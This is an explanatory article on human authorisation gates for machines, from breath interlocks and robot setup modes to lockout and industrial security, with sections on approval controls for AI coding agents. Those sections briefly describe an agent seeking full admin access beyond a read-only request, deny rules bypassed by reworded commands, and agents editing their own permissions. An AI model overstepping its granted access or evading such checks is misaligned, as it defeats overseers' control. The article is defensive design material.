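# Human authorisation and access control for safety-critical machines

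## What it means to make a machine's operation depend on its user

Some machines will not start or carry out a dangerous operation until a check on a person succeeds. Such a check is called a gate. Gates are used in factories, vehicles, weapons and software, and they differ considerably in what they require of the person.

A car with a breath-alcohol interlock will not start until the driver blows into the device. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's guidelines, *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), say the device is meant to prevent the car from starting when the driver's breath alcohol is at or above a set level.

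While a worker is teaching a factory robot a task, the robot's arm moves only as long as the worker holds a switch on a portable control unit. The worker may have to stand within the arm's reach. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, calls the switch an enabling device. The American robot standard requires it to have three positions, so that either letting go or squeezing hard stops the motion. *3PE Teach Pendant Installation*, a manual from the manufacturer Universal Robots, requires the operator to maintain a "controlled grip".

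The third case is Claude Code, a software coding agent in which a language model writes and runs code on someone's computer. According to documentation from its maker, Anthropic, in manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person at the keyboard sees the proposed action and clicks to allow or refuse it.

These devices draw partly on the older practice of machine safety, where the basic part is the interlock, which blocks an operation until a stated condition holds. Hutter (2007), in *Interlocks as machine safety devices*, gives the household examples of a food processor whose motor will not run with the guard off and a car that starts only with the gear selector in Park. Both conditions concern the machine, whereas a breath-alcohol interlock depends on the state of the driver. Hutter's snow thrower is an intermediate case, since its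 engine or blade stops when the user leaves the controls.

The other field is computer security, which uses the term "access control". NIST, the US standards institute, defines this as granting or denying specific requests, whether to use information and services or to enter a building. Safety engineers mostly try to prevent slips, while security engineers mostly try to stop intruders, and this affects how hard a gate must be to defeat. A food-processor guard is still good if a determined cook can defeat it, because few cooks want to touch the blade, but a lock that can't stop a determined burglar has failed at its main job.

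### Five things a gate can test

A check on a person can concern identity (who they are), permission (what they may do), physical condition, disposition (their intentions and character), or consent to one particular action. A machine can observe some of these far better than others.

Authentication means establishing who someone is, as a phone does when it unlocks to its owner's fingerprint. NIST's glossary, compiled from US government publications, has more than a dozen definitions of the word, and several use the phrase "establishing confidence" in an identity. That wording is more careful, because the machine receives only a password, a card or a fingerprint, and the person's identity must be inferred from it. A card, for example, gives the same reading whether its owner or a thief presents it.

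Authorisation is establishing that a person, or a system acting for them, may perform a given operation, as when a warehouse truck accepts a licensed driver's badge and refuses a visitor's. One definition in NIST's glossary covers privileges granted to "a user, program, or process", so the holder need not be human. Permission is a decision that someone has recorded, not a natural property of the person, and the machine looks it up. The look-up can be exact and still give the wrong result if the list is out of date or the card belongs to somebody else. Permission also tends to stand in for something harder to check. OSHA treats unauthorised entry to a robot's space as a hazard because the person may not know the dangers or which safeguards are active, and a name on a list is only a rough substitute for checking that knowledge.

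Physical condition is the most measurable of the five. A sensor can measure the alcohol in a person's breath or detect whether they are gripping a switch. But these readings are usually only a proxy for what matters. A breath test measures only alcohol, so a sober driver who has been awake for thirty hours will pass despite possibly being unfit to drive. The reading also doesn't identify the person tested, so a test of condition depends on the right person having taken it.

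No instrument measures a person's intentions or character directly, so any gate that tests them has to infer them from what the person says and has done before. A narrow version of this already exists in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which the request was for read-only access to billing data, but the agent sought a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Inferring what someone wanted on one occasion from a written request is feasible, if fallible, but judging whether that person intends harm is much harder.

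A machine can register a keypress with near certainty, but whether the person read and understood the proposal is an inference, and in practice usually an assumption. It can also be unclear what the person consented to. Anthropic shows a typical approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. The prompt describes the action ("Run the test suite"), displays the exact command and offers four answers. A plain yes covers only that command. Another yes creates a standing permission for the same kind of command to run without a prompt in later sessions on the same project. A third yes switches the whole session to auto mode, in which a classifier takes over the reviewing. The fourth answer, no, stops the command. All three yes answers have the same immediate effect, but only the plain yes limits consent to the proposed action.

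The five tests depend on each other, so a designer who needs to know one thing about a user often has to establish two or three. A permission is only as reliable as the authentication behind it, and consent counts for little if the person giving it has no authority to do so.

### Who is checking whom

With the breath device, a machine checks a person, while with the approval prompt, a person checks what a machine proposes to do. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the machine does nothing until a person acts, but they fail in different ways. In the first, errors come from sensors, lists and thresholds. In the second, the person is in effect the sensor and the decision rule, and errors come from hurry, boredom and misplaced trust.

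Many systems both check the person and have a person check the machine. In a robot cell, the enabling device is a check on the worker. The same cell may also need what OSHA calls attended program verification, in which a person inside the robot's space watches it run its programmed tasks at programmed speed to see whether they are right. Similarly, a developer using a coding agent reviews its commands but is also subject to a permission check. According to Anthropic's documentation, an administrator can turn off auto mode for a whole organisation, and the software then blocks the developer from using it.

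Two further terms describe the person's role while the machine works. With a human in the loop, an action waits for a person's decision, as in Claude Code's manual mode. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as when a developer follows an auto-mode session on screen, ready to interrupt it. The arrangement can change within a session. Anthropic reports that Claude Code goes back to manual approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can make no progress. A new default can also change the arrangement for many users at once. Recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in one widely used code editor.

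The term "on the loop" requires somebody to be watching, and people can use it too loosely. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic lists, has research agents that work overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. If nobody watches the agents during the night, that review is inspection after the fact. This may be adequate for code that can wait for a reviewer, but not for an irreversible action.

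### The parts of a gate

*Ignition Interlock Model Legislation*, a template for state laws from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), defines an ignition interlock as a device that connects the ignition to a breath analyser, prevents a start if the driver's alcohol level exceeds the calibrated setting, and requires further tests during the drive. This definition includes most of the general parts of a gate. A gate has a condition that ought to hold, a sensor or credential that supplies evidence about it, a decision rule, a means of blocking the operation, a response to failure, and a record.

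A machine can receive a signal that a condition is met when it is not. In one robot accident described by OSHA, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. The condition that mattered was that nobody stood in the robot's way, but the sensor detected only a beam of light.

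A decision rule turns the evidence into a yes or a no. The breath device uses a single threshold. Under NHTSA's guidelines it blocks a driver who is exactly at the set level, while under AAMVA's wording it blocks only a driver who exceeds it. Software can use more elaborate rules. Anthropic's agent checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require a prompt, then rules that allow the action, and it applies the first rule that matches. A rule denying every command for a cloud service therefore also blocks a harmless listing of files, even if a more specific rule allows the listing.

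If the user did want that listing, the refusal is a false rejection, which means the control blocked something it should have allowed. The opposite error, allowing something that should be blocked, is a false acceptance. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, for example, most of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command that the experimenters had slipped into a prompt. For a given sensor, reducing one error usually increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence. A lower alcohol threshold stops more impaired drivers but also strands more fit ones.

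Rules written for software are also weak because they match the form of a request rather than its effect. In Claude Code, a rule against commands beginning "git push", which send code to a remote server, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program. Whether the variant runs depends on the other rules and settings that apply.

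The blocking mechanism must be outside the control of whatever it restrains. Robot engineers and software engineers follow nearly the same principle. OSHA's glossary defines a limiting device as one that stops robot motion independently of both the control program and the application program. In Claude Code, the surrounding software, not the language model, enforces the permission rules, so written instructions can change what the model attempts but not what the software allows. Blocking must also cover every route to the operation. In robot safety, "single point of control" means that once one source has control of the robot, no other source can start it or override that control. Similarly, according to Claude Code's documentation, limiting the agent's web-fetching tool to approved sites achieves little if the agent can still run an ordinary command that downloads from anywhere.

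Some ways of blocking a machine are stronger than others. An interlock often only interrupts a control signal, while lockout isolates the machine from its power and secures the isolating switch with a lock. Hutter points out that US rules do not accept electrical interlocks as a substitute for lockout.

When the gate itself breaks, a fail-safe design goes to the least harmful state. Emergency-stop buttons commonly work this way because current flows through the button all the time, so a broken wire stops the machine. A fail-secure design stays locked on a fault. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, when Claude Code relies on a remote server to review an action and receives no verdict, it denies the action.

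For a press at rest, the two policies have the same result, because the locked state is also the harmless one. They differ when being locked is itself dangerous. A fire exit, unlike a vault, should release in a power cut. A moving car is another case, because an engine that cut out in fast traffic would create a new hazard. AAMVA's definition requires tests during the drive but applies the block only to starting the engine.

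Whether a gate is fail-safe depends on the fault. *Safety Applications*, a chapter of the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia, describes a circuit in which a worker must press two buttons at once to start a machine, a common way of keeping both hands clear of it. A break in one of the wires makes starting impossible, which is only a nuisance. A short circuit elsewhere starts the machine with nobody touching it. A contact that jams shut has no immediate effect, but from then on one button is enough to start the machine. This last fault is hard to notice during an inspection, because the machine behaves exactly as before if the worker keeps pressing both buttons.

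The record is the part designers can most easily leave out, because a gate can open and close without one. A record can show afterwards who passed, on what evidence and with whose approval. It can also show whether somebody has altered the gate. OSHA suggests that employers monitor the checksums of a robot's safety settings for this purpose. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, and comparing it with the one from the last inspection quickly shows whether anyone has changed them.

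## Deciding which operations need a gate

Every gate slows legitimate work, and people try to bypass gates that slow them too much. Designers therefore restrict only some operations. They usually list the operations, rate the risk of each, try to remove the hazards, and only then choose controls for the risk that is left.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) makes a version of this procedure compulsory for manufacturers. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. A manufacturer must set out the limits of the machine, identify the hazards, estimate how severe and how probable an injury is, decide whether the risk needs reducing, and reduce it if so. The limits include "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that departs from the instructions but results from predictable human behaviour. Reaching round a guard to free a stuck carton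 probably counts, so the manufacturer can't dismiss it by pointing to the manual.

### Listing and rating the operations

The list of operations that might need a gate has to go beyond normal production. According to *Safe interventions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, many injuries happen when operators adjust a machine or clear a blockage, because people plan these interventions less well than scheduled maintenance. For a packaging line, the list might include starting the line, clearing jams, cleaning, changing tools and editing the safety settings.

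For an AI agent, each entry on the list of operations should specify the target and the data as well as the tool. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Code as Agent Harness* that the same command may be safe in a disposable test environment and unsafe in a production system. A network request may be harmless when it fetches documentation and risky when it sends out local data. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that several agents working together can carry out composite actions that none of them could alone, so some entries should be sequences of operations.

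It is then useful to rate each operation on severity, reversibility, frequency and the time available. Severity is the worst credible result. Reversibility matters especially for software, because people can undo many software mistakes but not an injury such as a crushed hand. *Agent Reliability Profiles* grades twelve classes of agent action largely by reversibility. Reading data is at the bottom, contacting a customer counts as hard to reverse, and creating further agents or giving them credentials is at the top because it extends what the system can do. Judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. However, the grading leaves out data theft, which may be the main risk for an agent that reads medical records.

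An operation that workers perform ten times a shift creates more chances for an accident than one they perform monthly, but a gate on it also takes up more of their time and gives them more reason to defeat it. Frequent dangerous operations are therefore the best candidates for redesign.

Time available covers both how quickly harm follows the command and how long the operation can safely wait. A press closes faster than a supervisor can react, so any check must come before the stroke. But closing a valve on a leaking tank shouldn't wait for anyone's approval. The Machinery Regulation reflects this difference by giving the stop control priority over the start controls.

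*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the level of human supervision and whether one action can set off others. A rubric like this helps a designer avoid overlooking a factor, but simply adding the ratings can give a rare, irreversible action the same score as a frequent, harmless one. It is safer to require a gate whenever the rating on any one dimension is severe.

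### Removing the hazard before checking the person

Once the risks are rated, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce them in a fixed order, which safety engineers call the hierarchy of risk reduction. Manufacturers must first eliminate the hazard or minimise it through design, then add protective measures such as guards and interlocks, and finally inform users about the remaining risk and any training or protective equipment they need. For the packaging line, a designer might move an adjustment point outside the danger zone, so that nobody needs authorisation to enter the zone for that adjustment.

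HSE's *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures* applies similar reasoning to people who must enter dangerous machinery, for example to clear a blockage. It ranks locking out the power supply first and key exchange second. In key exchange, the worker takes a key from the control panel and uses it at the gate to release a second key. The machine can't restart without the panel key, and the gate holds that key until the second one is returned, so nobody can restart the machine while the worker has the second key inside. An ordinary interlocked gate ranks lower, because somebody could close it and start the machine with a person still inside. HSE ranks two measures last and judges them unacceptable: a padlocked gate that relies on workers to cut the power before they open it, and a "system of work" that relies on an operator and the controls to keep the machine still.

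A check on a person generally ranks below a change in design because it leaves the hazard in place for everyone who passes. A trained, sober and authorised worker can still lose a hand in a press. The check also introduces false acceptances and false rejections. The key exchange system depends on a person too, but the machine doesn't have to assess anyone's identity or competence. It improves on the padlock because it relies much less on somebody remembering the procedure.

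The hierarchy is less useful when the hazard is part of the machine's function. A weapon has to be able to injure people, and a manually driven car has to respond to its driver, even a drunk one. In these cases a check on the user may be one of the main controls left. The options also depend on who is applying the hierarchy. Under the machinery standard EN ISO 12100, both manufacturers and users should take all available measures, according to OSHwiki, an encyclopaedia from the EU's workplace-safety agency. But a factory that has bought a machine can rarely redesign it, so it has to rely more on guards, procedures and permissions.

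Developers can also design hazards out of software by restricting what an agent can access. An agent without credentials for the production database can't log in and delete it, even if a reviewer approves the deletion. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe layers of containment, from a restricted process and file system to network limits and spending caps. They note that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI can offer a fully automatic mode because it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. These restrictions also block some useful work, such as installing a package from the network.

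For the risk that remains, the designer can block the operation until a condition holds, limit it, warn people, or record it. Blocking suits operations where a check can predict severe harm. Limiting suits work that has to happen near the hazard, such as setting up a machine with its guard open. The Machinery Regulation allows this if, among other requirements, the dangerous parts move only while the operator keeps a control pressed and only in reduced-risk conditions, commonly low speed. A warning is weaker because it works only if people notice it and have time to act. The Regulation accepts a warning signal before a machine starts only if the operator can't see that the danger zone is empty and the control system can't prevent a start while someone is inside. Recording doesn't directly prevent harm, so it suits actions that somebody can correct later.

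### Where the gate can sit

The simplest arrangement is a gate before the machine starts. A breath-alcohol interlock works this way, and it interrupts nothing because the car is still parked. However, conditions can change after the start. The Machinery Regulation partly addresses this by requiring a deliberate action to restart a machine after any stoppage or to significantly change its operating conditions, though it exempts automatic operation where this creates no hazard.

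Placing the gate at a change of mode leaves routine work unrestricted and limits who can enter a more dangerous mode. A machine tool may run normally for any operator but require a key or access code to enter its setting-up mode. The Regulation allows a selection method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The risk is that an authorised person leaves the machine in the restricted mode, so that the next person can use it without authorisation.

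A gate at each action gives the closest control but takes the most time. It suits an AI agent's payments better than a saw's individual cuts. Continuous gates, such as the enabling device on a robot's control unit, test a condition throughout the operation and stop the machine when that condition is no longer met. They can respond when a worker lets go in fright, but this works only if stopping is safe.

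Stopping a machine often doesn't make it safe, at least not immediately. Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power from the machine's drives at once, from a category 1 stop, which uses power to bring the machine to rest and then removes it, as Schneider Electric, a manufacturer of control equipment, explains. After a category 0 stop, motion continues until friction overcomes inertia, according to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*. A heavy flywheel can therefore keep turning after the gate has triggered the stop. This is why the Regulation requires some guards to cut off the motion and also stay locked until the danger has passed.

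Cutting the power can also release something that the power was holding. According to an early edition of the emergency-stop standard (ISO, 1996), magnetic chucks and brakes may need to keep running during a stop. An electromagnetic chuck grips a workpiece only while current flows, so if it loses power while the piece is spinning, it may throw the piece across the workshop. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* also gives examples of controlled stops in high-speed printing presses and in cold mills, which hold metal sheet under high tension. Before fitting a continuous gate, a designer therefore has to specify what the machine does if the check fails during an operation, such as slowing down, finishing the cycle or moving to a safe position.

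Software has a similar problem. If a gate halts an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in both and others in neither. It is better to place the gate before the first change and have a person approve the whole transfer.

### Allow, notify, require approval, forbid

Designers of AI agents usually sort actions into a few tiers, and four cover most cases. An allowed action runs without involving anyone. Under a notify rule, the system tells a person about the action and runs it, sometimes after a short delay in which they can cancel. An approval rule holds the action until a person agrees, and a forbidden action doesn't run. Products offer different tiers. For example, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the code editor Cursor lets administrators choose between allow, warn, deny and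 "step-up", which normally means stronger authentication.

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Actions that are easy to undo and limited in effect belong in the allow tier. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run computing workflows. These agents can read logs and query documentation freely and, by default, work within the user's own project files. The notify tier fits actions that people can reverse if they learn of them soon enough, such as changing a shared setting. Notification works poorly for sending an email, because the recipient may have read it before the sender sees the notice.

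Approval is for actions that are sometimes right but harmful when wrong. The examples in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) include permanently blocking a bank account, releasing sensitive information outside an organisation and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. In *PegasusAI Studio*, submitting a workflow requires confirmation even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. The designer must also decide what happens if nobody answers. Under *UPA*, a request that times out either ends or stays on hold, and never counts as approval.

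An approval rule also relies on the reviewer to tell a good request from a bad one. If the reviewer sees only an account number and an amount, approval adds little but delay. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times), Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each checkpoint controls. He accepts that accountability may still require a checkpoint even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

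The forbidden tier is for actions with no legitimate use in the agent's job and actions for which even one mistaken approval would be intolerable. Changes to the gate itself are strong candidates, since an agent that can edit its own permissions can move any other action into the allow tier. The Machinery Regulation similarly bars industrial machines and their operators from changing settings or rules where this could create a hazard.

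Like Claude Code, Huang and Zhou's design checks the forbidden list first. It then checks the allowed list and sends everything else, including actions nobody foresaw, to a human reviewer. This default is cautious, but it can produce many requests if the lists are short.

### How much reviewing a rule creates

The number of reviewers follows from a simple product:

reviewers = agents × calls per hour × share referred × minutes per review ÷ 60

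Suppose an organisation runs 50 agents, each makes 20 tool calls an hour, the rule refers 10% of calls to a person, and each review takes two minutes. Of the 1,000 calls made each hour, 100 need review, which takes 200 minutes, or about 3.3 full-time reviewers. The 10% is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. In *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of agent runs when a bank takes on new customers. A run can contain many calls, so the comparison is loose.

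The figure of 3.3 reviewers is a minimum because it assumes that reviewers never pause and that requests arrive evenly. With three reviewers, the queue grows by ten requests an hour. With four, a standard queueing formula for random arrivals gives an average wait of about two minutes before a review begins, and a fifth reviewer cuts that to about 24 seconds. Maintaining even the minimum around the clock takes about 14 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

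The referral rule has a far larger effect than small changes in staffing. Suppose that of the 1,000 hourly calls, 600 only read, 300 make edits inside the agent's own workspace, 80 make reversible changes elsewhere, and 20 are irreversible or affect outsiders.

| What the rule refers to a person | Calls referred per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible or external actions | 20 | 0.7 |
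| Those, plus reversible changes outside the workspace | 100 | 3.3 |
| Those, plus edits inside the workspace | 400 | 13.3 |
| Every call | 1,000 | 33.3 |

Moving the 80 reversible changes from approval to notification removes four-fifths of the work, and a person still decides on every action in the most serious group. The saving depends on sorting the changes correctly, because if one of the 80 turns out to be irreversible, the notice arrives too late to prevent it.

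Requiring approval for every action slows work and adds expense, although it ensures that no dangerous action falls outside the rule. An agent making 20 calls an hour would spend 40 minutes of each hour waiting for two-minute reviews, even if a reviewer were always free. McKinsey estimates that human oversight already makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent.

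Referring every call can also be less safe than the original rule. If the organisation keeps its 3.3 reviewers, they have 12 seconds for each call. Suppose the original rule refers 90% of harmful calls and reviewers with two minutes catch 80% of those, so that 72% of harmful calls are stopped. Referring every call does better only if reviewers catch more than 72% in 12 seconds each. Most of the requests they see would be harmless, and people tend to pay less attention as prompts repeat.

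The manager would be right if there were 33 reviewers and their attention didn't decline, since the share stopped would rise from 72% to 80%. But that would take ten times the staff. Improving the rule would usually be cheaper, and that requires knowing what the rule misses. Reviewers could look for misses by also examining a random 1% of the 900 calls an hour that the original rule lets through. This would add nine calls an hour, or about a third of one person's time.

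## Checking who the operator is and what they may do

A machine can recognise a permitted operator by something the person carries, something they know or a feature of their body. In a factory this usually means a metal key, a radio-frequency badge, a code or a fingerprint. None is best everywhere, because they fail in different ways and the consequences of each failure depend on the machine.

### Keys, codes, badges and fingerprints

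| Credential | Loss | Sharing | Copying | Wrong refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal key | Noticeable, but the plant may have to change the lock | Easy, though the lender goes without | Easy for common key types | Rare |
| Code | People forget it | Easy, and nobody notices | Easy for anyone watching | Typing errors |
| Radio-frequency badge | Noticeable, and simple to cancel | Easy, though the lender goes without | Depends on the electronics | Damaged badge or outdated list |
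| Fingerprint | Rare | Difficult | Possible from a print left on a surface | Dirt, gloves, cuts |

A code is harder to control than a key, which a worker who lends it will probably want back. Workers can share a code and still use it themselves, and nobody can count how many people know it. Some plants make this worse by keeping a master password on a note stuck to the screen. Short codes are also easy to guess. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations, so someone who can try one every five seconds, with no limit on attempts, will find the right one in about seven hours on average.

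A manager can cancel one badge without changing anyone else's, but the simplest badges transmit a fixed number that an inexpensive reader can record and write to a blank card. The trade magazine CPP describes a stronger design in an article promoting a product from Pilz, a German maker of safety equipment. Each transponder key has a unique 64-bit identifier, and a company can add its own encrypted signature so that the reader refuses any key without it. This should stop an outsider from programming a blank key, but a colleague could still borrow a valid one.

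Fingerprints are hard to lend, but two readings of the same finger are never identical, so the reader has to accept a near match. Tightening the match threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. If 40 workers each log in ten times a shift, a reader that wrongly rejects 1% of attempts does so four times a shift. The plant then needs another way for workers to log in, and an intruder will try that one first. A worker whose fingerprint has been copied also can't replace it.

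Requiring both a badge and a code makes theft harder but causes more refusals. If the badge fails once in 200 attempts and the worker mistypes the code once in 50, the system refuses an authorised worker about once in 40 attempts.

### Roles and least privilege

The machine also needs a record of what each person may do. In a plant with 60 workers and 12 restricted functions, a manager who decided every case separately would make 720 decisions. Under role-based permission, the manager defines a few roles, such as operator, setter, maintenance technician and safety engineer, and assigns each worker to one. With four roles, the manager makes 48 decisions about functions and 60 about people. When someone changes jobs, the manager updates one entry.

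Least privilege is the principle that each role should include only the functions its work requires, and only for as long as it requires them. A setter has to move a robot slowly by hand but doesn't need to edit the robot's speed limit. If the role allowed both, anyone who borrowed the setter's badge could remove the limit that makes setting up reasonably safe.

A single scale of permission levels fits the principle badly, because anyone with the highest level can do everything on every machine. The Pilz key instead has 32 groups, each with its own permission levels, so a plant could give a technician high permission on presses and none on robots.

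Workers tend to keep permissions they should no longer have. A technician who moves to production may keep the old role, and a worker's training may lapse while the badge still works. An expiry date tied to the training record helps with both. Permissions can also be too restrictive. If nobody on the night shift is allowed to clear a common jam, someone will probably borrow a day worker's badge, and the log will record the wrong person.

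The plant also has to decide where to store the permissions. If they are on the badge, the machine can read them during a network failure, but a manager can't withdraw them until the badge is returned or the reader receives a list of cancelled badges. A central server allows immediate withdrawal, but the machine depends on the network connection.

### Setting up a robot cell

Suppose a setter has to correct the point where a robot picks up cartons inside a fenced cell. Designs vary, but a typical sequence is as follows.

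1. The setter requests a stop. The robot comes to rest, and the fence door stays locked until it does.
2. The setter puts a personal transponder key in the reader. The system looks up the key's permissions and offers setup mode, which an ordinary operator's key would not unlock.
3. The setter selects setup mode. The controller disables automatic running, limits the robot's speed and unlocks the door.
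4. The setter pockets the key and enters with the portable control unit, using its enabling device to move the robot.
5. After correcting the point, the setter leaves and closes the door.
6. From a place outside with a view of the whole cell, the setter checks that nobody is inside and presses a reset button. The robot still doesn't move.
7. The setter uses the key to select automatic mode, then presses a separate start button.

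The robot standard ISO 10218 limits the speed in step 3 to 250 millimetres a second. If a worker takes half a second to react, the arm travels 12.5 centimetres in that time, compared with a metre at two metres a second. The limit protects everyone in the cell, including anyone the badge check wrongly let in, such as an untrained person with a borrowed key.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), also requires that when a machine runs with its guard open, nobody can set off a dangerous movement by touching one of its sensors, deliberately or not. This addresses accidents like the one in which a robot struck a worker who had just cleaned a sensor's reflector.

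The reset and the start are separate because a closed door doesn't prove that the cell is empty. Carrying the key helps only if the controller requires that same key to return to automatic mode, since otherwise another setter could use their own. Even then, if two people enter on one key, the system records only one of them.

### Keys and padlocks that prevent a restart

In trapped-key interlocking, also called key exchange, the machine can't restart until a key comes back from the gate. An electric kiln needs only one key. Turning off the power releases the key, which then opens the kiln door and stays in the door lock until somebody closes the door. For a machine that keeps turning after the power is off, designers can add a timer or a rotation detector to delay the key's release.

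A larger installation may use an exchange box. Inserting the main key releases several personal keys, one for each worker who enters, and the box holds the main key until every personal key is returned. The box doesn't identify anyone. It relies on there being only one of each key, so a spare in a supervisor's drawer can defeat it. Some plants therefore keep duplicates off-site.

Lockout cuts off the power supply directly. The worker shuts the machine down, opens the isolating switch, fits a personal padlock to it, and releases any stored energy, such as air pressure or a raised load. The worker then tries to start the machine to confirm that it can't run. If several people are working on the machine, they attach a metal clasp with room for several padlocks, and each person fits their own. Nobody can close the switch until the last padlock is off.

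A permission list records who may start the machine, whereas personal padlocks let everyone who could be hurt prevent it from starting, including a cleaner who has no permission to run it. A single padlock belonging to the supervisor would be much weaker, because everyone's safety would then depend on the supervisor counting them correctly.

Tagout replaces the padlock with a warning label, which does not physically stop anyone. US rules generally require a lock where the switch can take one, unless the employer can show that tags protect workers equally well. The Machinery Regulation requires lockable isolators if reconnecting the power could endanger people, or if an operator can't check from every accessible point that it is still off.

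A large limitation of lockout is that it can't be used when a setter in the robot cell needs the robot to move. Setup mode exists for work that requires power, but it is less safe than lockout for work that doesn't.

### How often the safety function may fail

A reduced-speed limit is useful only if it works when somebody is in the cell. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) gives a method for designing the parts of a control system that perform functions like this, whether electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical. It grades each function from performance level a to e according to the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour.

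| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times assume continuous running. A dangerous failure is a fault that leaves the function unable to protect anyone, such as a door switch that signals "closed" when the door is open. It causes an injury only if somebody then relies on the function. Small failure rates per machine add up across a company. Two hundred robot cells that each run 5,000 hours a year accumulate a million hours annually, so a function at the upper limit of level d would fail dangerously in one of them about once a year, and a function at the upper limit of level e about once in ten years.

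Designers choose the required level by judging how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. A serious injury with frequent exposure and little chance of escape requires level e. If the robot moves slowly enough for the worker to step away, the requirement drops to d. To reach these higher levels, designers usually provide two independent channels and compare them automatically, so that the system detects a single jammed contact.

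The standard doesn't cover functions that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical process. Engineers normally rate such functions by their probability of failing when needed.

### Why a secure login may be unsafe

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them and sets security requirements, such as those for authentication, permissions and software integrity. Its four security levels define what a system should withstand, from casual or accidental violations at level 1 to deliberate attacks by people with sophisticated methods and extensive resources at level 4.

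These levels can't be converted into failures per hour. Parts wear out at rates that engineers can estimate, but an attacker can choose when to act, disable two channels at once and repeat a method that works.

A login for setup mode on an ordinary industrial computer might therefore meet a demanding security requirement and still be unsuitable as a safety function. It could have strong passwords, a limit on wrong guesses and a complete log. But if the computer froze with the permission still active, the machine might stay in setup mode after the setter had logged out, and nobody would have calculated how often this happens. The limit on guesses can also be dangerous, because an operator who mistypes a password during a leak may be locked out of the control that closes the valve. IEC 62443 therefore requires that access controls not block essential functions, and an emergency stop shouldn't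 need a login.

An access control can be reliable but insecure. A key switch with two monitored contacts may reach performance level e, which means its electronics will almost never fail. But if the manufacturer supplies the same key with every unit, anybody with a key from another machine can turn the switch. Safety and security also conflict during maintenance, because security engineers want to install software fixes quickly, while safety engineers have to test every change before they can rely on it.

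One solution, described by CPP, is to have a reader check the transponder key and a separate "safe evaluation unit" handle the safety side of mode selection. Engineers can then judge the reader by how well it resists copying and the evaluation unit by its failure rate.

In 2017, intruders used malware now called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were meant to shut the process down if it became dangerous. Each controller had a physical key switch and accepted new instructions over the network when the switch was in the programming position. Someone had left the switch in that position, so the intruders, who were already in the plant's network, could load their code remotely. A fault during the attack made the controllers shut the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery.

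A physical key is a strong defence against a remote attacker because somebody has to be at the cabinet to turn it. But it protects the controller only while the switch is in the running position. If an engineer walks away with the switch in the programming position, the controller stays open to changes. Turning the key back later might not have been enough, since analysts found that the malware, once installed, could accept commands in any switch position. An alarm that sounds whenever the switch leaves the running position would at least alert staff to the lapse.

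### What EU law will require

The Machinery Regulation requires that neither a fault in a control system's hardware or logic nor a reasonably foreseeable human error lead to a hazardous situation. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties".

Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. It must also be able to keep a log of interventions and of new safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Under the Regulation, this log is only for showing an authority that the machine complies, so it isn't meant as a record of workers' conduct.

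Machines that change their behaviour through learning and can operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct them at all times. Data on their software's safety-related decisions must be kept for a year.

These rules do not make a personal login compulsory. The Regulation allows functions to be restricted by category of operator, but it also accepts a mode selector that locks in each position, so a key switch would still be legal if the rest of the system met the requirements.

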